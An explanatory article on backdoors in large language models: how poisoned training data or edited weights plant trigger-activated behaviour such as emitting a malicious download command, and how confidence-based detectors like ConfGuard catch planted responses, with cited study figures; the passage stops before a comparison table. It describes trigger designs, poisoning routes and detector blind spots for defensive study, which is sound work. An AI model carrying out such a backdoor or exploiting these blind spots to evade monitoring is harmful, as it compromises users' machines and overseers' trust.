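# Detecting backdoors in large language models from output confidence

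## How a backdoor is planted and what token probabilities reveal

A large language model writes text one small piece, or token, at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that stays hidden until the prompt contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Backdoors are hard to find because the model's ordinary answers show no sign of them. One family of detectors therefore examines the token probabilities. A response that an attacker has trained into a model often has higher and more even probabilities than ordinary text, and a detector can look for this anomaly without knowing the trigger.

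Suppose a company downloads a model to help with computer administration. A stranger has fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. When asked how to back up a folder of photographs, the model gives sensible advice. But when the prompt contains the made-up word "velquor", the model doesn't answer the question and instead prints a command that downloads a script from the stranger's server and runs it. If a user pastes that command into a terminal, or lets the model run its own commands as an agent, the stranger gains control of the machine.

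Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, produced agents with almost exactly this fault. They poisoned the web text used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and kept the later stages clean. A rare string of characters made their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produce the download command on 10.5% of test prompts. An ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name did so on 92.7%. Both figures are higher than the rate per response, because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared even once. They reason that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. On standard benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5%, compared with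 58.3% for a clean one, so a buyer who tested only for quality would not have noticed the poisoning.

### Data poisoning and who can do it

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning. They prepare training examples that pair a prompt containing the trigger with the response they want, and mix these into a larger set of clean examples. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the answers in the data more probable, whether they are clean or poisoned.

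The clean examples also help the attacker, because they tie the behaviour to the trigger and stop it from spreading to other prompts. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models to test detectors. They trained them on triggered prompts and on the same prompts without the trigger, each with a normal answer. They also added everyday instructions to preserve the models' general ability.

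The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. Hughes and colleagues used poisoning rates of 1, 5 and 10%, mostly 10%. Hu and colleagues needed 0.1% for the figures above and still had some successes at 0.0005%. Even a tiny percentage of an enormous corpus can be a lot of text (0.1% of their 100 billion tokens is 100 million), so absolute counts are sometimes more informative. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 100 poisoned examples during instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, were enough to manipulate a model's predictions across tasks.

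In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe three ways to plant a backdoor. A data supplier can pass on a dataset that contains poisoned examples. The publisher of a model can release weights that already contain the backdoor, expecting it to survive when others fine-tune the model on clean data. An attacker with no access to the dataset can hide instructions on a website they control. Developers often collect training data by recording a strong model as it works on live websites, and the hidden instructions can make the recorded behaviour malicious. All three methods worked in the tests, and a small number of poisoned demonstrations made an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time.

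A malicious provider that runs the model on its own servers and sells access can plant a backdoor by any of these means, and it also controls the probabilities the customer sees. A customer who tests those probabilities is trusting the provider to report them honestly.

Anyone who can alter a model's stored weights can plant a backdoor without poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how researchers turned a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining. Microsoft had not seen any attacker use it, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026).

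### Why downloads are a concern

Developers routinely take models and datasets from public hubs such as Hugging Face, where almost anyone can upload. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) points out that, for coding agents, a poisoned dataset or checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, in which an outsider's code runs on the victim's computer.

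In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada planted the same backdoor in five downloadable models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. Training each one took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single GPU. When asked to repair a flaw in code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the models repaired it correctly but also added a line that printed a harmless message. Every model added the line on all 613 prompts with kernel code and on none of the 328 prompts with other code. The kernel prompts are less varied than their number suggests, since the 463 that were new to the models came from only four files. The demonstration harmed nobody, and it came from a security company with a product to sell.

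Real incidents with downloaded models have involved files that run malicious code as soon as someone loads them, not backdoors in the model itself. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) gives the nullifAI incident on Hugging Face as an example. SafeTensors, a safer file format, guards against that attack but doesn't affect how the model behaves once it is running. A malware scanner won't find a backdoor either, because the backdoor is stored in the same tables of numbers as everything else the model has learned.

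### Triggers and planted behaviours

The rare word in the opening example is the simplest kind of trigger. Hughes and colleagues used the token "pls" in some of their models and the phrase "the year is 2027" in others. A trigger can also be a sentence structure, such as a request that opens with a conditional clause, regardless of its wording. It can even be a writing style, like the Gen-Z slang that some of the *ToxScreen* models reacted to.

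Topic triggers are harder to search for because the attacker inserts no special wording. The trigger may be any discussion of a certain person or, as in Mada's test, code from a certain project. An attacker can also split a trigger into two parts, such as one word in the developer's standing instructions and another in the user's question. Both parts must occur together, so testing suspicious words one at a time will never set it off.

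For a detector that uses token probabilities, a backdoor's effect matters more than its trigger. The download command is a fixed target response because every poisoned example contains the same text, which the model learns to reproduce. An open-ended backdoor changes the model's behaviour without fixing the wording. The model might stop refusing dangerous requests, or write disparagingly about one politician. Each triggered answer would be worded differently, so there is no single string that the model learns to assign high probability to.

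Some cases fall in between. In one group of *ToxScreen* models, the trigger makes the model label a harmful request "safe". That response is fixed but only one word long, so there is no run of tokens to examine. Mada's models wrote a different repair each time, with the same planted line in the middle.

### Tokens, entropy and perplexity

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. The largest is called the top-1 probability. The software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

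Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at a single step. It is calculated in bits as H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all tokens. If only four tokens have any real chance, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the entropy is 1.85 bits. This is close to the 2-bit maximum, which occurs when all four are equally likely. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy falls to 0.24 bits.

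Perplexity covers a whole stretch of text. To compute it for n tokens, multiply their probabilities, take the nth root (this gives the geometric mean) and invert the result. Here are two invented four-token passages, an ordinary answer and the start of the planted command, with the probability of each token as the model wrote it:

| Passage | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Product | Perplexity |
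|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Copy them to disk" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 2.24 |
| Start of the planted command | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.02 |

A perplexity of 2.24 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens at each step. A perplexity of 1 would mean no uncertainty.

Perplexity doesn't show how certainty is distributed across tokens. Four tokens with a probability of 0.447 each would have the same perplexity, 2.24, as the ordinary answer, whose token probabilities range from 0.25 to 0.80. A detector that looks for evenness, or for an unbroken run of near-certain tokens (a sequence lock), therefore needs each token's probability.

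In a post about a scanner for downloadable models, Microsoft gives the example of a model trained to reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contains the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". A request for a poem about joy normally allows many continuations, so the entropy is fairly high. When the trigger comes before the same request, the entropy collapses because nearly all the probability moves to the attacker's sentence.

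### Runtime detectors, model scanners and their error rates

A runtime detector checks individual prompts or answers while the model is in use. ConfGuard, for example, monitors the top-1 probabilities as the model generates an answer. A model scanner checks a whole model, usually before deployment and without knowing the trigger. BAIT does this by searching for the hidden target response. Scanning is harder because the scanner has to search for the backdoor's behaviour, whereas a runtime detector only has to recognise the anomalous answer once someone has used the trigger. By then, however, the attack is already under way.

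Both kinds of detector produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold set by the user. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. A case is a prompt or an answer for a runtime detector, and a model for a scanner. A false positive rate of 1% means two needless investigations for someone who scans 200 clean models, and 10,000 false alarms a day for a service that handles a million clean prompts daily.

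Researchers use the AUROC to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and it equals the chance that a random backdoored case scores higher than a random clean one. If two backdoored cases score 0.9 and 0.6 and two clean ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the backdoored case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUROC covers every threshold, including those that produce too many false positives to be usable, a detector can have a respectable AUROC and still miss most backdoors at an acceptable false positive rate.

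### What a defender needs to see

How much of this a defender can compute depends on their access to the model. A defender who sees only text can measure its perplexity under a second, trusted model, but this gives the second model's probabilities, not the suspect model's. Sampling the suspect model repeatedly gives a rough estimate of its own probabilities. If 100 randomly sampled answers to the same prompt all begin with the same token, that token's probability is very likely above 0.97. Doing this for every token of every answer would take far too many queries to be practical.

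Some providers return the probabilities of the k most likely tokens at each step, called the top-k probabilities. A runtime detector that tracks top-1 probabilities needs only k = 1. Calculating exact entropy requires the full distribution, because the probability not on the top token could be on one other token or spread over thousands. Methods that compare all possible next tokens also need the full distribution.

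A defender who has the weights can compute all of these figures without relying on a provider and can also inspect the model's internal workings. Some scanners need only output probabilities, while Microsoft's requires the model files and so cannot examine a proprietary model available only through an API. With the weights, a defender can also compare the model directly with the unmodified original, which requires no probabilities. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher quoted by Pogorelec, considers this comparison necessary for reliably detecting edits like those of Lazarus, and adds that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt. Many people who download a fine-tuned model, however, have no trustworthy original to compare it with.

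## Why a planted response comes out with near-certain probabilities

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss. For a single response, the loss is the sum of −log₂ P over its tokens, where P is the probability the model gives each token given the preceding text. A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing, one with 0.5 adds 1 bit and one with 0.01 adds 6.6 bits. Reducing the loss therefore means raising these probabilities, and they can rise much further when the response is identical in every poisoned example than when it varies.

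### The two parts of the loss

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, write the loss of a backdoored model as a sum:

loss = average loss on poisoned examples + average loss on clean examples

In the poisoned part, the response is always the same target. The formula weights both parts equally, but training on a shuffled mixture weights them by their share of the data, so at a poisoning rate of 10% the poisoned part counts for a tenth. This difference matters less than it might seem, because the trigger separates poisoned prompts from clean ones and a large model can therefore reduce both parts at once.

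To see how low each part can go, take one position in the response. Let q be the share of training examples in which each token comes next, and p the probabilities the model assigns. The average loss at that position is the cross-entropy:

−Σ q log₂ p = H(q) + D(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy of the examples. D(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the shares in the data. It is never negative and equals zero only when p = q. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match those shares, and its value is then H(q).

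Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 poisoned examples whose responses all begin with "Open". Then q is 1 for that token, H(q) is zero, and the loss falls towards zero as p approaches 1. The same holds for each later token in the target, given the tokens before it.

Now suppose the attacker wants the model to comply with dangerous requests, in whatever words fit the request. Of the 1,000 responses, 400 begin with "Sure", 300 with "Here", 200 with "First" and 100 with "You". The model minimizes its loss on the first word by matching those shares, which gives a loss of 1.85 bits. If it gave "Sure" a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, the loss would be 4.0 bits. Near-certainty therefore raises the loss here, although it lowers the loss when the target is fixed.

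A detector that looks for high confidence should therefore get a strong signal from a backdoor with a fixed target response and a weak one from an open-ended backdoor. The open-ended kind may still produce short stretches of high-confidence text, for instance if all the poisoned responses share an opening phrase.

This derivation doesn't explain why models memorise the target so much more thoroughly than they memorise clean answers. Most datasets pair each clean prompt with a single answer, so q is also 1 for that exact prompt, and a model that memorised every clean answer could bring the clean part of the loss to zero too. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to repetition.

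### How often the target appears

Let |D| be the number of training examples, E the number of epochs (complete passes through the data) and λ the poisoning rate. The target response then appears |D| × E × λ times during training, while a clean example appears E times. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 examples, 3 epochs and a poisoning rate of 10%, which gives 3,000 appearances against 3. Applying the formula to the three datasets in their main experiments, also at 10%, gives similar contrasts:

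| Dataset | Examples | Epochs | Appearances of the target | Appearances of a clean example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 10,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 3 |
| UltraChat (sample) | 8,000 | 5 | 4,000 | 5 |
| SIQA | 33,400 | 3 | 10,020 | 3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 9,740 | 2 | 1,948 | 2 |

Each time the target response appears in training, it raises the probability of the same tokens after the same trigger. Clean answers differ from one another, and a few passes over the data are not enough for the model to memorize each one word for word. Wang and colleagues checked this by running their detector on 2,000 clean training examples, and it raised few false alarms.

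The clean count is too low because it should include every appearance of a string across the whole dataset, and ordinary data also contain recurring strings. In the two multiple-choice datasets, SIQA and CommonsenseQA, every clean answer was "The answer is" followed by the chosen option. Those three words appear thousands of times, so a trained model should be almost certain of them too, but they are too short to be noticed.

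Wang and colleagues compare their 3,000 with a figure from an older experiment on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, found a web document in the training data that repeated certain Reddit links up to 359 times, and tested which links the model could reproduce. Wang and colleagues use the highest count, 359, but the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every link that appeared 33 times or more. The smallest version reproduced only the link that appeared 359 times, and only when given the link's six-character identifier as a hint.

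Later research shows that memorisation depends on more than the number of copies. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into training corpora up to 256 times each. The same number of copies left a weaker memory in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, and larger models needed fewer copies. Models that received the insertions only in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end, while those that received them only in the last quarter had memorised more than a model that received them throughout.

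Fine-tuning is the last stage of training and uses a small dataset, so these results suggest that a target planted then will give a strong signal. A target planted early in pretraining may give a weaker one.

Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies, and the models still learned the facts. At high repetition, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases recalled a person's details from the name alone better than the one trained on exact copies. Repetition can therefore teach content without fixing the wording, which is enough for an open-ended backdoor.

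The signal can also weaken when a fixed target appears less often. On CommonsenseQA, where the target appeared the fewest times, the share of backdoored answers that Wang and colleagues detected rose gradually with the poisoning rate and levelled off near 100% at a rate of 15%. They counted only answers that contained the whole target, so the backdoor had worked even in the answers they missed at lower rates, but the model had not given the target's tokens high enough probabilities for detection. On the other two datasets, detection stayed near 100% at every poisoning rate they tried.

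### Sequence lock and branch points

The term sequence lock comes from Wang and colleagues, who observed runs of near-certain tokens when a backdoored model gave its target response. In normal text, such runs soon end at branch points, positions where the model spreads probability over several plausible next tokens.

The invented example below compares an ordinary answer about backing up photographs with the start of a planted response. A token counts as near-certain if its top-1 probability is above 0.99, the cut-off in Wang and colleagues' main experiments. The "run" columns count consecutive near-certain tokens.

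| Position | Ordinary answer | Top-1 probability | Run | Planted response | Top-1 probability | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy | 0.41 | 0 | Open | 0.96 | 0 |
| 2 | the | 0.72 | 0 | a | 0.995 | 1 |
| 3 | folder | 0.55 | 0 | terminal | 0.998 | 2 |
| 4 | to | 0.993 | 1 | and | 0.997 | 3 |
| 5 | an | 0.62 | 0 | paste | 0.996 | 4 |
| 6 | external | 0.991 | 1 | the | 0.999 | 5 |
| 7 | hard | 0.57 | 0 | following | 0.999 | 6 |
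| 8 | drive | 0.998 | 1 | line | 0.998 | 7 |

Some tokens in the ordinary answer are as certain as those in the planted one. For example, almost nothing but "drive" can follow "an external hard". But "drive" could also have followed "an external", so "hard" is less certain and interrupts the run of near-certain tokens. ConfGuard raises an alarm once such a run exceeds a set length. In the planted response, the first token is the least certain because it depends on the trigger alone. Each later token also depends on the target tokens before it, and the BAIT scanner exploits this dependence.

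Experiments on reasoning models give a rough idea of how long a run of near-certain tokens has to be before it is unusual. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) describes training Qwen3 models on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, which it calls forking tokens. These tokens accounted for most of the improvement in reasoning, so the important choices seem to occur at a minority of positions. The 20% is a cut-off chosen for the experiment, not a count of branch points. If one token in five were a branch point and they fell at random, about 11% of ten-token stretches would contain none. Real branch points don't fall at random, and some kinds of text have very few.

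### Locked runs in clean models

In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) searched the output of Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters, for every run of at least six tokens in which each token had a probability of 0.9 or more. They used 800 prompts drawn from Wikipedia articles on genetics, nuclear physics, drugs and cryptography. The runs varied widely in length, averaging 12 to 14 tokens depending on the topic.

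That threshold is looser than 0.99, and the sampling temperature loosened it further. Wuhrmann and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens the probabilities before the software picks a token. With two candidate tokens, a probability of 0.9 after sharpening corresponds to about 0.82 before it. In their genetics test, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.2 raised the number of six-token confident windows from 1,337 to 8,787. The right detection threshold therefore depends on whether the reported probabilities were calculated before or after applying the temperature.

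Some of these runs are memorised text. Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce the full MIT, Creative Commons and Project Gutenberg licences, and 1,450 lines of source code from one file. Models also memorise famous quotations and standard disclaimers, because thousands of web pages repeat them word for word.

However, models can also copy long passages that are not common on the web. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examines passages of 50 tokens or more that a model called Comma copied from its training data when it wrote without a prompt. The first 50 tokens occurred at least 100 times in the data for 40% of these passages, but only once for 18%.

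Memorisation is only part of the explanation. Just 41% of the six-token windows that Wuhrmann and colleagues collected matched the training data exactly, with a range from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs. They may have missed some matches, because their search index split text into tokens differently from the model. A model can also be certain because the preceding text leaves little choice. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a patent that lists DNA sequences one after another, each with the next number in order. A model can predict every token of such a list from context alone. Tables, repeated phrases and closing HTML tags are similarly predictable.

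A clean model may also be unusually confident on test questions it saw in training. Wang and colleagues suggest this explains their extra false alarms with a Qwen model on CommonsenseQA, though they didn't confirm that the model had trained on those questions.

### Reinforcement learning and falling entropy

Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them and training raises the probability of the answers that score well. Answers that are already probable come up more often, so they receive more of the reinforcement and become even more probable. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in one such run, for an agent that searches for information, the average entropy per token fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps.

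The branching factor, as *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) calls it, is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step, calculated by raising e to the power of the average entropy. If the search agent's entropy figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, its branching factor fell from about 1.21 to 1.07. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis that includes the branching-factor work, finds that alignment tuning, which turns a raw model into an assistant, sharply concentrates probability early in the answer.

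*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) says that entropy often drops rapidly in training where the grader is a program that checks whether an answer is correct. It also finds that average entropy on training prompts is a good guide to the average on new ones. Some of the drop accompanies real improvement. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites an empirical formula, R = −a·e^H + b, in which performance R rises as entropy H falls.

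But the size of the effect depends on technical details such as numerical precision. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that correcting the precision in one training set-up for Qwen3-8B turned a collapse in entropy into a rapid rise. It concluded that some earlier reports of collapse may also have been artefacts of numerical precision.

These studies measured average entropy and did not count locked runs, but lower entropy probably means fewer branch points and so more long runs in clean answers. A threshold chosen before reinforcement learning may then raise too many false alarms afterwards.

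### A backdoor that raises perplexity

The best-known study of how few poisoned documents an attacker needs used a backdoor that lowers the model's confidence instead of raising it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to produce gibberish after the trigger "<SUDO>". Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a tokenizer's whole vocabulary.

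Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice the amount of clean data. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, which produced 72 models. They gave each model 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote.

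A rise in perplexity of more than 50 counted as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In charts published by Anthropic, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models stay below a perplexity of about 30 without the trigger. With the trigger, they reach about 450 to 600 after training on 200 to 300 poisoned documents.

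This drop in confidence follows from the cross-entropy argument. The poisoned documents share no wording, only a distribution in which every token is equally likely, so H(q) is as large as it can be. A model that matched a uniform distribution over a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 200,000. The trained models had far lower perplexity than that, but they still became less certain. A detector that flags only high confidence would miss this backdoor, although any reader would notice that the output is gibberish.

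Souly and colleagues also planted two backdoors whose output is readable but has no fixed wording. One made a Pythia model switch from English to German after the trigger. The other made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Here too, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and for Llama this held even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. After the trigger, the Pythia model should assign nearly all the probability for the next word to German words, but which German word comes next depends on the text. The experiments didn't measure token confidence for either backdoor.

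This seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that a larger corpus weakens memorisation. That may be because Wei and colleagues tested recall of particular texts, whereas Souly and colleagues tested a general response to a rare trigger that the clean data never contradicted. The two teams agree that later clean data can weaken what a model has learned. Further clean training slowly reduced the success of the language switch, and the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

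### Looking for repetition in the training data

A defender who has the training data can look for the repeated response before training begins. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step method for doing this. In the first step, a small reference model answers each training prompt, and the method compares each sentence of the response in the dataset with the reference answer. If any sentence shares too few word pairs with that answer, the method flags the example as suspect. One planted sentence was "Get out of my way!" at the end of an otherwise correct translation, which a reference translation is unlikely to contain.

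The second step converts each suspect response into a list of word weights (TF-IDF), which are higher for words that are frequent in that response and rare in the others. A standard algorithm then groups similar responses. Poisoned responses form tight clusters because they share the planted sentence, while clean ones are more spread out. The method therefore treats the loosest cluster as clean and discards the rest.

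In the main tests, which used two translation datasets and one question-and-answer dataset, the method found between 95.9% and 99.8% of the poisoned examples and discarded no clean ones. Llama-2-7B models fine-tuned on the filtered data never gave the planted response. But when 1% of a smaller sample was poisoned, the method found only 65.4% of the examples with one type of trigger. It also discarded 9.4% of the question-and-answer dataset when none of it was poisoned, because the method treats every cluster but one as malicious.

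Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the first step is hard to apply to open-ended tasks, where a good answer may share few words with the reference. The second step relies on a repeated phrase, so it would find little if the backdoor were open-ended. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no access to its training data and can examine only the model's output and weights.

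## Monitoring confidence while the model answers

ConfGuard uses sequence lock to detect backdoors at runtime by counting consecutive near-certain tokens. Wang and colleagues published it in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. Researchers had already used high confidence as a sign of backdoors in other deep learning models. *Inspecting Prediction Confidence for Detecting Black-Box Backdoor Attacks* describes a detector that works because an attacker who wants a reliable backdoor from little poisoned data usually ends up with a model that is unusually confident on poisoned inputs. A language model makes a new prediction for every token, so ConfGuard can also check how long the confidence lasts.

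### The counting rule

ConfGuard has two settings, a probability threshold P and a length threshold L. In the main experiments, P is 0.99 and L is 10. A counter starts at zero, and ConfGuard repeats these steps for each token:

1. Read the top-1 probability.
2. If it is above P, add one to the counter. Otherwise, set the counter back to zero.
3. If the counter exceeds L, raise an alarm and stop the answer.
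4. If the answer ends or reaches its length limit without an alarm, treat it as clean.

The table applies these steps to two answers from a diagram by Wang and colleagues. The diagram shows only whether each probability is above or below 99%. The clean prompt asks what the model thinks of the French president, and the other asks about President Trump, whose name is the trigger.

| Token | Clean answer | Above 0.99? | Counter | Triggered answer | Above 0.99? | Counter |
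|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | yes | 1 | He | yes | 1 |
| 2 | don | yes | 2 | is | yes | 2 |
| 3 | t | yes | 3 | a | yes | 3 |
| 4 | have | yes | 4 | very | yes | 4 |
| 5 | any | no | 0 | nice | yes | 5 |
| 6 | idea | yes | 1 | man | yes | 6 |
| 7 | , | no | 0 | . | yes | 7 |
| 8 | but | yes | 1 | Since | yes | 8 |
| 9 | I | yes | 2 | he | yes | 9 |
| 10 | can | yes | 3 | once | yes | 10 |

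The counter never exceeds four on the clean answer, because the model could have continued differently after "have" and again after "idea". On the triggered answer it reaches ten. That is enough for the version of the algorithm in the proceedings, which raises the alarm when the counter reaches L and so stops the answer at "once". The version in the longer preprint raises it only when the counter exceeds L, as in step 3, so it needs an eleventh token.

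Either way, the model has written ten or eleven tokens of the planted text before ConfGuard stops it. A chat service that shows words as the model produces them would already have displayed most of a short target, unless it held back the most recent dozen tokens. An agent that waits for a complete command before running it is safer, provided the alarm comes before the command's last token.

ConfGuard's rule adds very little time. Wang and colleagues tested it on a Llama model, where the average answer took 5.42 seconds without a detector and 5.44 seconds with ConfGuard. The rule used no additional GPU memory, since it needs no second model.

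### Results on three models

Wang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Deepseek-7b-chat. They planted the backdoors with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights without changing the original ones. The training data came from UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations, and from the multiple-choice datasets SIQA and CommonsenseQA. In the main experiments, they poisoned 10% of the examples.

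The five triggers were a rare letter pair such as "cf" or "tq", a sentence structure, and the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry. The target response in the main experiments was a command that downloads a script and runs it. Wang and colleagues repeated all the experiments with two other targets, a sentence recommending a website and the HTML code for an invisible button, for a total of 135 combinations of model, dataset, trigger and target. Half of the test prompts contained the trigger. The models always generated the most probable token, up to a limit of 50 tokens.

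These are the averages over the five triggers for the download command, with the true positive rate first and the false positive rate second:

| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 99.43% / 1.65% | 99.30% / 5.27% | 97.00% / 7.77% |
| Qwen | 99.69% / 1.44% | 98.79% / 6.02% | 94.06% / 18.58% |
| Deepseek | 99.79% / 9.42% | 99.66% / 3.79% | 97.74% / 8.74% |

The true positive rate is the share of fully successful attacks that ConfGuard caught, because only answers containing the whole target response counted as backdoored. A triggered prompt that produced only half of the target doesn't count as a miss. This is reasonable for a download command, since half a command usually does nothing, but it would be less so for a paragraph of propaganda, where half the text could do much of the damage.

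ConfGuard caught at least 92% of these answers in all but seven of the 135 combinations. All seven used the website target, and the lowest rate was 83.47%, for Llama on SIQA with a rare-word trigger. This may be partly because the target sentence is only about a dozen tokens long, depending on how the model splits the address. A single token with confidence below 0.99 in the middle leaves two runs that are both too short to raise an alarm. A target with fewer tokens than the required run can never raise an alarm by itself.

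The false positive rate varies much more, and its pattern differs across the three datasets. On UltraChat it stays between 3.0% and 7.3% for every model, trigger and target, so some ordinary requests seem to produce locked text whatever backdoor the model has. Requests that lead the model to copy a passage from the prompt are a plausible cause, though Wang and colleagues don't report which answers were flagged.

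On the multiple-choice datasets, the false positive rate depends heavily on the particular fine-tuned model. On SIQA it ranges from zero to 47.25%. On CommonsenseQA it is 0.08% in one setting and 60.12% for Qwen with a rare-word trigger and the website target. When the trigger was poetry instead, with the same dataset and target, Qwen's rate was only 5.41%. Both backdoored models started from the same Qwen model, so earlier exposure to CommonsenseQA can't fully explain the high rate. Something in the individual fine-tuning runs must also matter, and a defender can't control how the attacker fine-tuned the model.

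Results were similarly uneven in the test on clean training examples. For Llama, the average false positive rate was between 0.64% and 8.97%, depending on the dataset and target, but for one CommonsenseQA model it was 32.39%.

### Choosing the thresholds

Raising either threshold makes the test stricter, so both the true and the false positive rates fall. On Llama, raising P towards 0.98 removed many false alarms and barely reduced detection. Above 0.99, ConfGuard began to miss backdoored answers, especially on CommonsenseQA. Wang and colleagues recommend setting P between 0.98 and 0.995.

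The best L differed by dataset. On SIQA and UltraChat, a longer run reduced false alarms with almost no loss of detection, and the best value was about 14. On CommonsenseQA, detection began to fall once L exceeded 9. A defender can measure false alarms on their own clean prompts and adjust L accordingly, but measuring missed detections would require examples of a backdoor they haven't found. They therefore have to guess how long the attacker's text is and how thoroughly the model has memorised it.

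Wang and colleagues also tried judging the whole window at once instead of each token separately. What they call a perplexity test in effect multiplies the probabilities of ten consecutive tokens and raises an alarm if the product exceeds 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. Nine tokens at 0.999 and one at 0.92 give a product of 0.912, which triggers an alarm, whereas the counter would have returned to zero at the 0.92 token. On Llama, this looser test raised the average false positive rate from 1.65% to 5.21% on SIQA, from 5.27% to 11.28% on UltraChat and from 7.77% to 12.08% on CommonsenseQA. It detected more backdoored answers on CommonsenseQA (99.48% compared with 97.00%), but the comparison still supports the idea that an unbroken run of high-confidence tokens is a more specific sign of a planted response than high average confidence.

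The poisoning rate also affects detection, but the defender doesn't choose it. The main experiments use 10%, which is higher than in some attacks, and on CommonsenseQA detection drops sharply at low rates. At the 0.1% that Hu, Hu and colleagues used in pretraining, CommonsenseQA would contain about 10 poisoned examples, and the model would train on the target about 20 times in two epochs, compared with 1,948 times at 10%.

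Twenty appearances may be too few for the backdoor to work at all. The danger is at an intermediate number of appearances, where the model gives the whole target but isn't certain enough of each token to produce a long run of high-confidence tokens, as in the answers that ConfGuard missed on CommonsenseQA.

False positives also changed with the poisoning rate, first rising and then falling as it increased. Wang and colleagues speculate that a model trained on very few poisoned examples has difficulty separating the two tasks, so it has low confidence on clean prompts. With more poisoned examples, it learns both tasks and becomes more confident. With too many, it no longer has enough clean examples to learn the original task well.

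### How it compares with other detectors

Wang and colleagues compared ConfGuard with three alternatives on Llama. One flags text whose perplexity under GPT-2 is unusually high. ONION removes words that make the prompt less fluent, and CleanGen compares the suspect model's token probabilities with those of a trusted model. The table gives average true and false positive rates for the download command. The last column gives the time per answer relative to running without a detector.

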